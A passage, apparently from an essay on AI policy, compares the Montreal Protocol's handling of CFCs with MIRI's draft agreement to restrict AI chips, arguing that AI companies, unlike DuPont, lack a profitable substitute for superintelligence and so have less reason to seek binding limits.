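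Some of this carries over to AI. A handful of companies make the essential products, as with CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and MIRI's draft agreement would do the same with AI chips. Governments started with limits they could accept and strengthened them later. They signed the protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

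DuPont could stop selling one refrigerant and sell another in its place, but AI companies have no equivalent substitute for superintelligence. Specialised AI for medicine or engineering might replace some of what OpenAI and Anthropic hope to earn from superintelligence, but their investors are paying for a system that can do almost any job. Until something else looks as profitable, those companies will have less reason than DuPont had to ask governments for a binding limit.
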